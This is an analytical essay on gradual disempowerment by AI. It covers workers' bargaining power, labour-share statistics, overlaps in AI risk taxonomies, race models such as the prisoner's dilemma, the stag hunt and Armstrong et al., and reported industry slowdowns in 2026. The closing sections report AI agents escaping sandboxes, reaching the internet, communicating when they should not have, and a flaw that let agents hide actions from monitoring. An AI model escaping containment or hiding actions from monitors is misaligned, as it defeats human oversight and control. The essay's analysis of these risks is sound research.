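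Evidence from oil states gives the objection some support. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and an efficient civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

But Norway is a less demanding test than it seems. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so the Norwegian government still has a strong interest in productive citizens. Norway shows that a good government can manage a large unearned income, but not what would happen if nearly all revenue came from machines.

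History also suggests that people can be essential and still have little power. Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies were strongly hierarchical, even though their rulers depended completely on the people who worked the land. To have leverage, people need some way to withhold their work, such as a union, a right to leave or a rival employer. This weakens the claim that institutions serve people because they need them, since laws and organisations also matter.

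Kulveit and colleagues give a partial answer, that dependence on people at least limited how badly rulers could treat them. A lord whose peasants all starved would have no harvest. Drago and Laine add that a change in who is needed can change who has power. Bronze was scarce, so armies relied on a small elite in chariots. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. One example can't show that military technology caused the change, but this one fits the argument better than the peasant example does.

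Owning shares may be safer than relying on wages, though most people own few. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But an aristocrat's wealth was mostly in land, whereas an ordinary investor today can own a small part of thousands of companies. Diversified ownership would protect people fairly well against backing the wrong industry, but not against a government that changed the rules of ownership.

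### Could AI represent people?

If AI systems were trustworthy, they could advise people and argue on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves proposed research on AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep pace with competitors' systems. Such delegates could warn millions of voters about a proposed law that would weaken their position, and help them organise against it.

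This would be very useful while votes still counted, but good representation doesn't give people bargaining power. A tenant with an excellent lawyer still depends on a court that will enforce the lease. If a government no longer needed its citizens, a perfect delegate could tell it exactly what they wanted without changing its decision. The government and the largest companies would also have AI advisers, possibly better ones.

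Timing therefore matters. Drago and Laine doubted that AI tools for cooperation would arrive before AI began replacing labour on a large scale. They may be too pessimistic, because current AI can already explain a bill to a voter but can't yet do most people's jobs. It is harder to predict whether people would use such tools to protect their leverage than whether the tools will exist.

### How far the oil comparison goes

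Drago and Laine's choice of examples makes the resource curse look simpler than it is. They mention that the Democratic Republic of Congo has $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals and terrible poverty. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, so they can't free a government from needing taxpayers. In the statement they quote, the World Bank blames the poverty on conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

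Oil states also sell much of their output to other countries, so they can grow rich even if their own citizens can't afford to buy anything. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no foreign workers to buy the products either. Drago and Laine answered that governments, companies and wealthy people would buy from one another, for example to build robots and data centres or to colonise Mars. That is possible, but oil states aren't evidence for it.

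In other ways the comparison may understate the problem. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and bureaucracy, and its rulers have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and it would keep improving. Rich democracies would start with better institutions than most oil states had, but their citizens might lose their leverage more completely than the citizens of any oil state have.

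### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

Some recent employment data resemble the first stage of pyramid replacement. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) updates a study of US payroll records from the company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI language models might be able to do.

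Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (89 rather than 110 per cent of its November 2022 level). In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

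The gap came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Both findings fit what Drago and Laine predicted. But total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment across all ages grew by about 4 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

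Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not claim that AI had caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They wrote in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the update, that no single study could be definitive.

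Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming said that junior hiring seemed to start falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspected remote work. Employ America, a policy research group, found that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before most companies used AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

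These objections apply most directly to the claim that AI explains the weak job market for young people in general. They are less damaging to the narrower finding that exposed occupations have fallen behind since 2022, although Deming's point about timing applies to both. AI is a plausible partial cause, but how much it contributes is unknown.

Even a large effect on junior hiring wouldn't mean workers as a whole had lost leverage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers had grown in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. If AI makes these workers more productive, employers may need them more. The risk comes later, when they retire and companies have trained too few replacements. By then AI may do the senior work as well, or companies may find that they still need people and have to pay them more.

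### Labour's share of income

A falling share of income for workers would be more direct evidence of weaker bargaining power. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share as the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. It reported 52.8 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary third-quarter figure of 53.0 per cent and also calls it a record low, which implies that the Bureau had revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

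Those figures cover businesses outside farming, but a measure of the whole US economy gives a similar result. According to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of all income in the third quarter, and 2026 was on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of the US economy had stayed close to 60 per cent for more than a century. The Bureau's series, which differs from the data source they used, has been much less stable. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* puts the share at over 64 per cent as late as 2001, with substantial drops after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009 and another since the beginning of 2025. Generative AI can't explain the earlier drops. GDN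 Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline.

AI might have contributed to the latest drop in the labour share, but the labour share alone can't show this. Owners don't receive all the money that doesn't go to workers. The Tax Foundation estimates, in a figure cited by Texas Border Business, that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income goes towards replacing worn-out equipment and about 10 cents goes to taxes. Computers and software wear out quickly, so a boom in building data centres can reduce labour's share of output even if employers need just as many people.

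US employers still needed people. They had about 7.5 million vacancies in September 2026, according to The Tribune, and layoffs had barely changed. The low labour share means that workers were getting less of what the economy produced. That is consistent with weak bargaining power, but it isn't evidence that companies could do without workers.

Employment figures alone can't show whether people still have political leverage, because a country could have full employment while its government got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines to keep order. Drago and Laine suggested watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and a large rise in the share coming from AI companies would be a warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues also proposed measuring how much democratic processes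 still influence what governments do.

Economic and political leverage can also change independently. In November 2026, with labour's share of income near a record low, American voters returned control of Congress to the Democrats, as Common Dreams reported. Workers could still replace a majority even as their share of income declined. Employment figures don't show whether the new majority would do what they wanted.

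## Do the taxonomies mix causes, processes and outcomes?

Most arguments about slow failure follow the same sequence. Competition pushes companies to automate, managers hand decisions to AI systems, and people end up without the bargaining power or the skills to take the decisions back. Competition is a cause, delegation is a process and enfeeblement is an outcome. Many taxonomies nevertheless list causes, processes and outcomes like these side by side as if they were separate risks, so a reader can easily count the same catastrophe three times.

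### What goes wrong when the list is mixed

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an AI race. If the race happens, the chance of permanent enfeeblement is 20 per cent. Otherwise it is 4 per cent, because people also delegate for convenience. The overall chance of enfeeblement is then 12 per cent, and 10 of those 12 points come from futures with a race. A taxonomy might list the risk from "AI race" as 10 per cent and the risk from "enfeeblement" as 12 per cent. Adding them gives 22 per cent, but if enfeeblement is the only possible catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent.

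The list would also lead a government to overestimate what a treaty could achieve. It attributes 10 percentage points of risk to the race, but preventing the race would reduce the risk by only 8 points, from 12 to 4 per cent, because enfeeblement would sometimes happen anyway.

A treaty signed after people have lost their skills would not bring the skills back. Retraining addresses that outcome directly, but companies still under competitive pressure may not give staff time to practise.

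These problems affect actual risk estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. Assuming no additional safeguards, they put the chance at 16.6 per cent for "competitive dynamics", 21.5 per cent for "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", and at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

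Those 18 figures add up to at least 180 per cent, so they can't be the chances of 18 mutually exclusive catastrophes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent or more. If the same few disasters appear under many headings, that chance could be as low as the highest single figure. We can't tell from the ratings which is closer to what the experts believed.

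Some of the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers and states more likely to release unsafe systems. Those systems would cause the damage, so the same disaster could also be classified under dangerous capabilities. The survey acknowledges a similar overlap between dangerous capabilities and weapons, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit either.

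With practical safeguards in place, the experts no longer gave competitive dynamics more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but they still gave dangerous capabilities more than that. Slowing the race would presumably also make dangerous systems less likely, but the two risks were rated separately, so the ratings can't show by how much.

### The eight hazards of 2022

In their guide for AI researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika called their eight items "hazards and failure modes". They defined a hazard as a source of danger and a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail, so even the heading covered two kinds of thing. Sorting the items by their main role in a sequence of events gives something like this:

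| Item | What happens | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Malicious people turn AI to destructive uses | Cause |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a faulty objective | Cause |
| Emergent functionality | A system unexpectedly develops new abilities or goals | Cause |
| Eroded epistemics | Misinformation and manipulation make people less rational | Process |
| Deception | A system misleads people | Process |
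| Power-seeking | A system acquires power to help it pursue its goals | Process |
| Enfeeblement | People lose know-how and self-government | Outcome |
| Value lock-in | One group's values, or a bad equilibrium, become permanent | Outcome |

Five of the eight hazards could occur in a single catastrophe, so a researcher who counted hazards would count it five times. A system with a faulty objective might seek power and deceive its operators, who depend on it too much to switch it off, and the result might be a permanent bad equilibrium.

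Some items are hard to classify as causes, processes or outcomes. Eroded epistemics could be an outcome, because a society that can no longer reason well has already suffered a serious loss. The definition of enfeeblement includes delegation, which is a process. The list omits competition because Hendrycks and Mazeika treated it separately.

Enfeeblement is also a risk factor for the other hazards, as the guide's own equation shows:

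Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The equation is only a rough guide, and the multiplication signs mean that the factors interact. Taken literally, though, it implies that if enfeeblement halved people's ability to cope, it would double the risk from every other hazard. Someone who scored enfeeblement as a separate hazard and also allowed for it in the other seven scores could count the same harm twice.

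### How the MIT repository files slow failure

Slattery and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to combine other people's taxonomies. The first version of their repository, released in August 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. They had searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents, followed citations, and asked the documents' authors what was missing. They recorded each risk as its authors had presented it. Then they tried to fit the risks into an existing taxonomy and changed its categories when risks didn't fit.

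The AI Risk Repository has two schemes, one for causes and one for hazards and harms, because a category like "diffusion of responsibility" could not go in the same scheme as one like "noisy training data". This was sensible, but the scheme for causes has no place for a motive such as keeping up with rivals, so competition became a category of harm. It had to be added as a new category because the taxonomy of language-model risks used as a starting point for the second scheme had no suitable one.

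| Category | Domain | Share of documents, August 2024 | Share of documents, March 2026 | Share of all risks, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Human-computer interaction | 24% | 33% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Human-computer interaction | 27% | 34% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 12% | 21% | 1% |

All three categories now appear in a larger share of documents, but this may reflect which documents the researchers added rather than growing concern among authors. The 1 per cent for competition does not show that it is unimportant, because the figure depends on how finely authors divide each subject. For example, an author might list one risk from competition and ten kinds of toxic content.

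"Loss of human agency and autonomy" contains all three stages of the argument about enfeeblement. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions and becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as a result. The longer description adds that organisations may hand over control to stay competitive. Coders could not clearly attribute half of the risks in this category to either humans or AI, compared with about a fifth across the whole repository. They attributed 65 per cent of the risks from competition to humans.

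Each risk can go in only one category, even when it fits several, and this has an odd effect on slow failure. The 2022 guide counts towards the 34 per cent of documents that mention loss of human agency, because it lists enfeeblement separately. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses enfeeblement at greater length but doesn't count. It is recorded under competitive dynamics, presumably because it treats enfeeblement as part of the AI race. *TASRA* doesn't count either, even though its longest story is about people losing control of the economy. The 34 per cent therefore measures how authors arranged their material as well as what worried them.

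Slattery and colleagues acknowledged that the repository doesn't capture interactions between risks. They also hadn't tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way.

### Separating risks from their sources

A more direct solution is to list the things that go wrong separately from the things that contribute to them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 kinds of risk and 50 sources of risk, based on 86 papers selected from an initial 1,781. It uses "systemic" roughly as the EU's AI Act does, for large-scale threats to whole societies or economies.

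The sources of risk include unclear responsibility, AI's speed, and its growing ability to replace people. Critch and Russell had made diffusion of responsibility a type of risk, but treating it as a source lets a taxonomy show how it can contribute to harm in the economy, politics and warfare without counting it as an additional catastrophe. The four risk factors in the 2024 international report, which include competition and slow regulation, serve much the same purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also discusses race dynamics separately from systemic risks such as enfeeblement.

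But the separation is incomplete. Uuk and colleagues put arms races under "security", one of their 13 risks. They list "governance" as another risk, but limitations in governance frameworks as a source of risk. "Control" includes both misalignment and the loss of control it may cause. Enfeeblement has no category of its own. The nearest is probably "irreversible change", which covers lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships.

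More careful sorting would fix only some of this, because one event can be both an outcome and a cause. When a regulator fails to keep up with AI, that governance failure is an outcome, but it is also a source of risk for a patient whom an unregulated system later harms. Similarly, enfeeblement results from delegation to AI and then makes it harder to recover from a blackout. Whether to classify something as a risk or a source of risk depends on which harm someone is trying to explain.

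The two lists also don't show which sources lead to which risks. Fifty sources and 13 risks make 650 possible pairs, many of which must be unimportant. Uuk and colleagues set out to describe the academic literature without judging whether its claims were plausible, so a source's presence on the list is not evidence that it has much effect.

### One story in six taxonomies

In the production web scenario, automated companies trade with one another until people can't stop them. How a taxonomy classifies this scenario depends heavily on the categories it uses.

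| Taxonomy | Where the story fits best | What a reader would notice | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Companies automate to keep up with rivals | The systems' harmful objectives, which fit better under rogue AIs |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility | No single group created the web | The competition that drives it |
| Slattery and colleagues | Competitive dynamics, loss of human agency, or AI goals that conflict with human ones | Whichever part the coder chose | The other parts |
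| Uuk and colleagues | Control, with unclear responsibility as a source | Several conditions contribute to one risk | The order in which things happen |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative risk, though the fit is loose | The danger grows without a superintelligent system | One industry causes the harm, and no outside shock is needed |
| 2025 international report | Passive loss of control, at least at first | People stop overseeing decisions | The objectives that later make the companies dangerous |

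None of these classifications is wrong, but they would lead officials to different policies. Officials could agree about every event in the story and still think they were dealing with different risks. One who saw the web as an AI race might try to limit competition, one who saw it as diffused responsibility might start with liability law, and one who saw only a problem of control might fund research on better objectives.

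### When overlap does no harm

The best defence of these taxonomies is that they were meant mainly to help people act, and a list can do that without tidy categories. A doctor may ask a patient about smoking, high blood pressure and chest pain, which belong to different stages of the same disease. Asking about all three is useful because the doctor doesn't know which stage the patient has reached.

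Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies use their categories as a checklist when reviewing a product. Some overlap between categories is better than a gap for this purpose, because listing a danger twice only wastes a little of the reviewers' time, whereas they may overlook a danger that isn't listed.

It can also make sense to choose categories by who can act, which is why Critch and Russell sorted harms by accountability. The four sources of risk in the 2023 overview also correspond roughly to different groups of people. Governments and companies would have to agree to end a race, managers can improve safety within an organisation, and technical researchers can work on rogue AI. A manager doesn't need to know where a maintenance problem falls in the sequence of events leading to a possible catastrophe.

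A strict order could also exclude indirect causes, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika advised against looking for a single root cause. Better safety culture, for instance, makes many accidents less likely, but nobody could predict which ones.

This defence is convincing when people use the lists to look for hazards, but it fails when they use them to divide up money. Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard that recommends effort in proportion to expected harm. Suppose a list has five categories with equal ratings, including competition, so each gets 20 per cent of the budget. If someone splits competition into a corporate race and a military race, and experts give each the same rating as before, competition's share rises to a third even though the danger hasn't changed.

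### The production web as a causal chain

Putting the events of the story in order gives a better idea of who could have stopped it, and when.

| Stage | What happens | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Companies that automate gain an advantage over those that don't | Governments, by applying the same limits to every company |
| Process | Companies hand decisions to AI and stop keeping readable records | Boards, auditors and regulators, while the companies still obey them |
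| Process | Automated companies trade mostly with one another | Governments and large customers, by keeping other suppliers in business |
| Outcome | People depend on the companies and can't stop them | Governments, but only at great cost |
| Outcome | The companies use up resources that people need to live | Possibly no one |

The systems' objectives are hard to place at one point in this sequence, because developers create them early, through training, but they do most of their damage at the end. Two separate developments therefore lead to the catastrophe. People lose the ability to stop the companies, and the companies' systems learn to pursue growth for its own sake. Human extinction is likely only if both happen.

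The two branches also show what partial success would achieve. Better objectives could keep people alive and well provided for, yet leave them with no control over the economy. If people instead kept the ability to shut the companies down, bad objectives might cause a series of expensive failures but not a catastrophe. A list with separate entries for competition and misalignment would not show either result.

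The chain also contains a loop, since each company that automates increases the pressure on the rest. Early action is therefore more valuable than it appears from the table, because a rule that keeps ten companies from automating also keeps them from putting pressure on their suppliers.

### Pathway models

In 2025, Chin published diagrams of this kind for six catastrophic risks because he thought warnings about AI rarely explained step by step how the harm would come about. Each diagram shows a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. It also marks places where people could intervene, either "upstream", near the hazard, or "downstream", nearer to the harm.

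For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI tool that can help design a dangerous organism. Someone uses the tool to make and release the organism, and the consequence is mass death. Developers can limit the tool's abilities to reduce the hazard, and health authorities can prepare for a pandemic to reduce the number of deaths.

For gradual loss of control, Chin used the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is the replacement of human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Here he thought upstream measures would be difficult because people want capable AI, and that most of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met. This difference between the two risks would be hard to see in a list that gave each a single line.

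The models only partly solve the problem of mixed categories. Chin defined gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defined accumulative risk, with a final shock that triggers the catastrophe. But the pathway he drew, in which people lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities, needs no such shock. A separate pathway leads from an AI race through international tension to war. A reader would have to join the two pathways to see how competition contributes to job losses.

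Chin also described every risk along seven dimensions, such as whether it is intentional and whether one AI system or several are involved, but this requires as much judgement as sorting risks into categories. He wrote that gradual loss of control could result from either competent or incompetent AI, while his summary table lists it only as competent. His assessment of its "reach" is also debatable. He treated the harm as confined mainly to people directly involved, yet a worker who never chose to use AI could lose a job because other people did.

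Each model covers only one scenario, and Chin did not estimate any probabilities. A pathway without probabilities can help people find places to intervene, but not choose between them. In the invented example of the AI race, a government could work out the value of a treaty only because it knew the chance of enfeeblement with and without a race. Nobody has reliable figures like these for slow failure.

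## Does competition leave people a choice?

Chin's diagrams mark places where people could intervene, which helps only if they are free to do so. In the accounts of AI races, natural selection and the production web, competition takes away much of that freedom, because anyone who is cautious loses to a less cautious competitor and the outcome is the same. If that were always true, warnings about slow failure would do little good.

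### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this trap is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) used it to describe a view they reject, that powerful countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every intellectual field. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and its rival faces the same choice.

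| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country refrains | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4 | 2 |

Like the two states considering a risky weapon, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both refrained. Promising to refrain doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

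If the penalty for racing were more than 1 point, a country would refrain as long as it expected its rival to refrain too. A penalty of more than 2 points would make refraining the better choice whatever the rival did.

### How much safety competitors give up

Real competitors can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety each competitor would sacrifice to win.

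In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

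Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting someone else win. But if it wins anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

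s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Each team then has an 8 per cent chance of winning and succeeding. If they had all chosen complete safety, each would have had a 20 per cent chance.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

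| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and adding teams usually doesn't either. But adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

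More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know every team's capability, the leading team has to give up enough safety to stay ahead of the team in second place, so it can be more careful if its lead is large.

Secrecy would not necessarily make a real race safe. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Their result is also about knowing how capable rivals are, whereas knowing that rivals have kept their safeguards could make a team more willing to keep its own.

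The model fits a race with a finish line, one winner and one moment at which a disaster either happens or doesn't. Competition between companies to automate their work has none of these. A company that keeps human reviewers may lose some customers this year and still be in business next year, so the pressure on it is weaker than in the model. But the choices of less successful companies matter more than in the model, because every company that stops reviewing decisions adds to society's dependence on AI.

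### When reassurance is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a race between countries is not really a prisoner's dilemma, and changed the payoffs in three steps. First, they lowered the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because racing makes catastrophes more likely and the winner would suffer from them too. One of these catastrophes is the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues described.

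Second, they reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A country might need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals, and a rival that was falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre running it.

Third, they raised each country's payoff from 3 to 5 if both refrain, because the two could then cooperate, for example on safety research. Now a country does best to refrain if its rival refrains (a payoff of 5 rather than 3) and to race if its rival races (1 rather than 0).

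Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare instead. Reassurance can be enough here, because a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. With these numbers, it should refrain if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cared only about the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little.

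After the first two steps, if its rival refrains, a country gets 3 whether it races or refrains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still leaves the country no worse off if its rival refrains, and better off if its rival races, so even slight doubt about the rival is a reason to race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the third step, in which cooperation brings large benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not try to estimate how likely countries are to cooperate enough.

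They did suggest how countries might build trust. Inspections could show whether a rival was keeping an agreement, and sanctions could make breaking it more costly. They were less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which might gain time but could also lead to war.

They took no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what. They considered such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In 2025 they thought no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries.

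Their argument works better for countries than for companies, because a large country would suffer much of the damage from a race it helped to start. Suppose 1,000 similar companies are making society dependent on AI. If one holds back, it reduces the problem by about 0.1 per cent and bears the whole cost of doing so. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, however bad the overall result would be. A government can solve this by applying the same rule to all of them, whereas reassurance would leave that reason in place.

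### Can society push back?

In these models, competitors respond only to each other. Jedlička argued that gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and *Gradual Disempowerment* also neglect how the rest of society would respond. He called them technologically deterministic, meaning that technology follows its own course and society mostly adapts. His objection applies at least as well to the earlier accounts of AI races. Boudry and Friederich had made a similar point about natural selection when they compared AI systems to domesticated animals.

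Jedlička's objection that the perfect storm includes only harmful feedback also applies to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Job losses, for instance, might lead to protests, and protests to laws that slow automation. He thought the scenarios left out several processes that could have this effect.

People might resist AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it does it, just as a healthy bank can fail if enough customers think it is about to. Jedlička introduced the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. But expectations can also speed up a race, as when one country wrongly believes that another has started one.

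Another is mobilisation. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt the data companies use for training. Jedlička thought skilled professionals threatened by AI might organise better than earlier workers did. He also expected conflict between people who had lost out because of AI and people whose livelihoods depended on it.

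Countries would also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls its economy. If AI spreads faster in some countries than in others, permanent disempowerment everywhere is less likely. A country that automated slowly might keep skills and working alternatives that others had lost.

The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discussed voters asking their government for protection and explained why this might fail. It is better understood as a reason to be less confident in any single account of the future. Jedlička did not estimate how strong the opposition would be or claim that it would succeed.

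Opposition could come too late. Jedlička accepted that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. If Drago and Laine are right, people would by then have little bargaining power left. Enfeebled people might not even want to revolt, because the machines would be serving them well. Jedlička also noted that people can become attached to AI systems, and some might defend these systems.

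Opposition to automation could also fail if rivals don't join in. If unions in one country prevent its ports from automating, shipping companies can send some of their cargo through a neighbouring country. The Luddites broke machines but did not stop industrialisation. Opposition has a better chance where the work has to stay local. If nurses insist on checking an AI system's decisions, their hospital can't respond by moving its patients abroad.

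### Companies that slowed down in 2026

If competition left companies no choice at all, none of them would slow down voluntarily. In 2026 two of the leading ones did.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained limited internet access |
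| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Higher standards for security and alignment |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the decision to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence about the hacking abilities of a model called Astra. OpenAI said that it "did not halt all research".

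OpenAI stopped training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get online. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and communicated with one another when they should not have been able to. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems, and it resumed training on 1 October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

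Anthropic's delay is better evidence that companies can restrain themselves, because no incident forced it. Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He called six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half the lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, but smaller research projects continued.

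Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, in a document where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, although only Anthropic decides when it ends.

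In the stag hunt, a company's restraint can reassure its rivals only if they can verify it. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, review its internal systems. The reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not confirmed this.

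On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories also publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A letter had already called for preparations to "pace the frontier", or slow down the most advanced AI development if necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi described a debate over when slowing down would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all. Preparing to slow down is a much smaller commitment than slowing down, but it might make a later agreement easier.

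### Pressure to keep going

A policy change at Anthropic in 2026 also supports the race argument. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behavior when teams know each other's capabilities, because only a team with a clear lead can be safe without falling behind.

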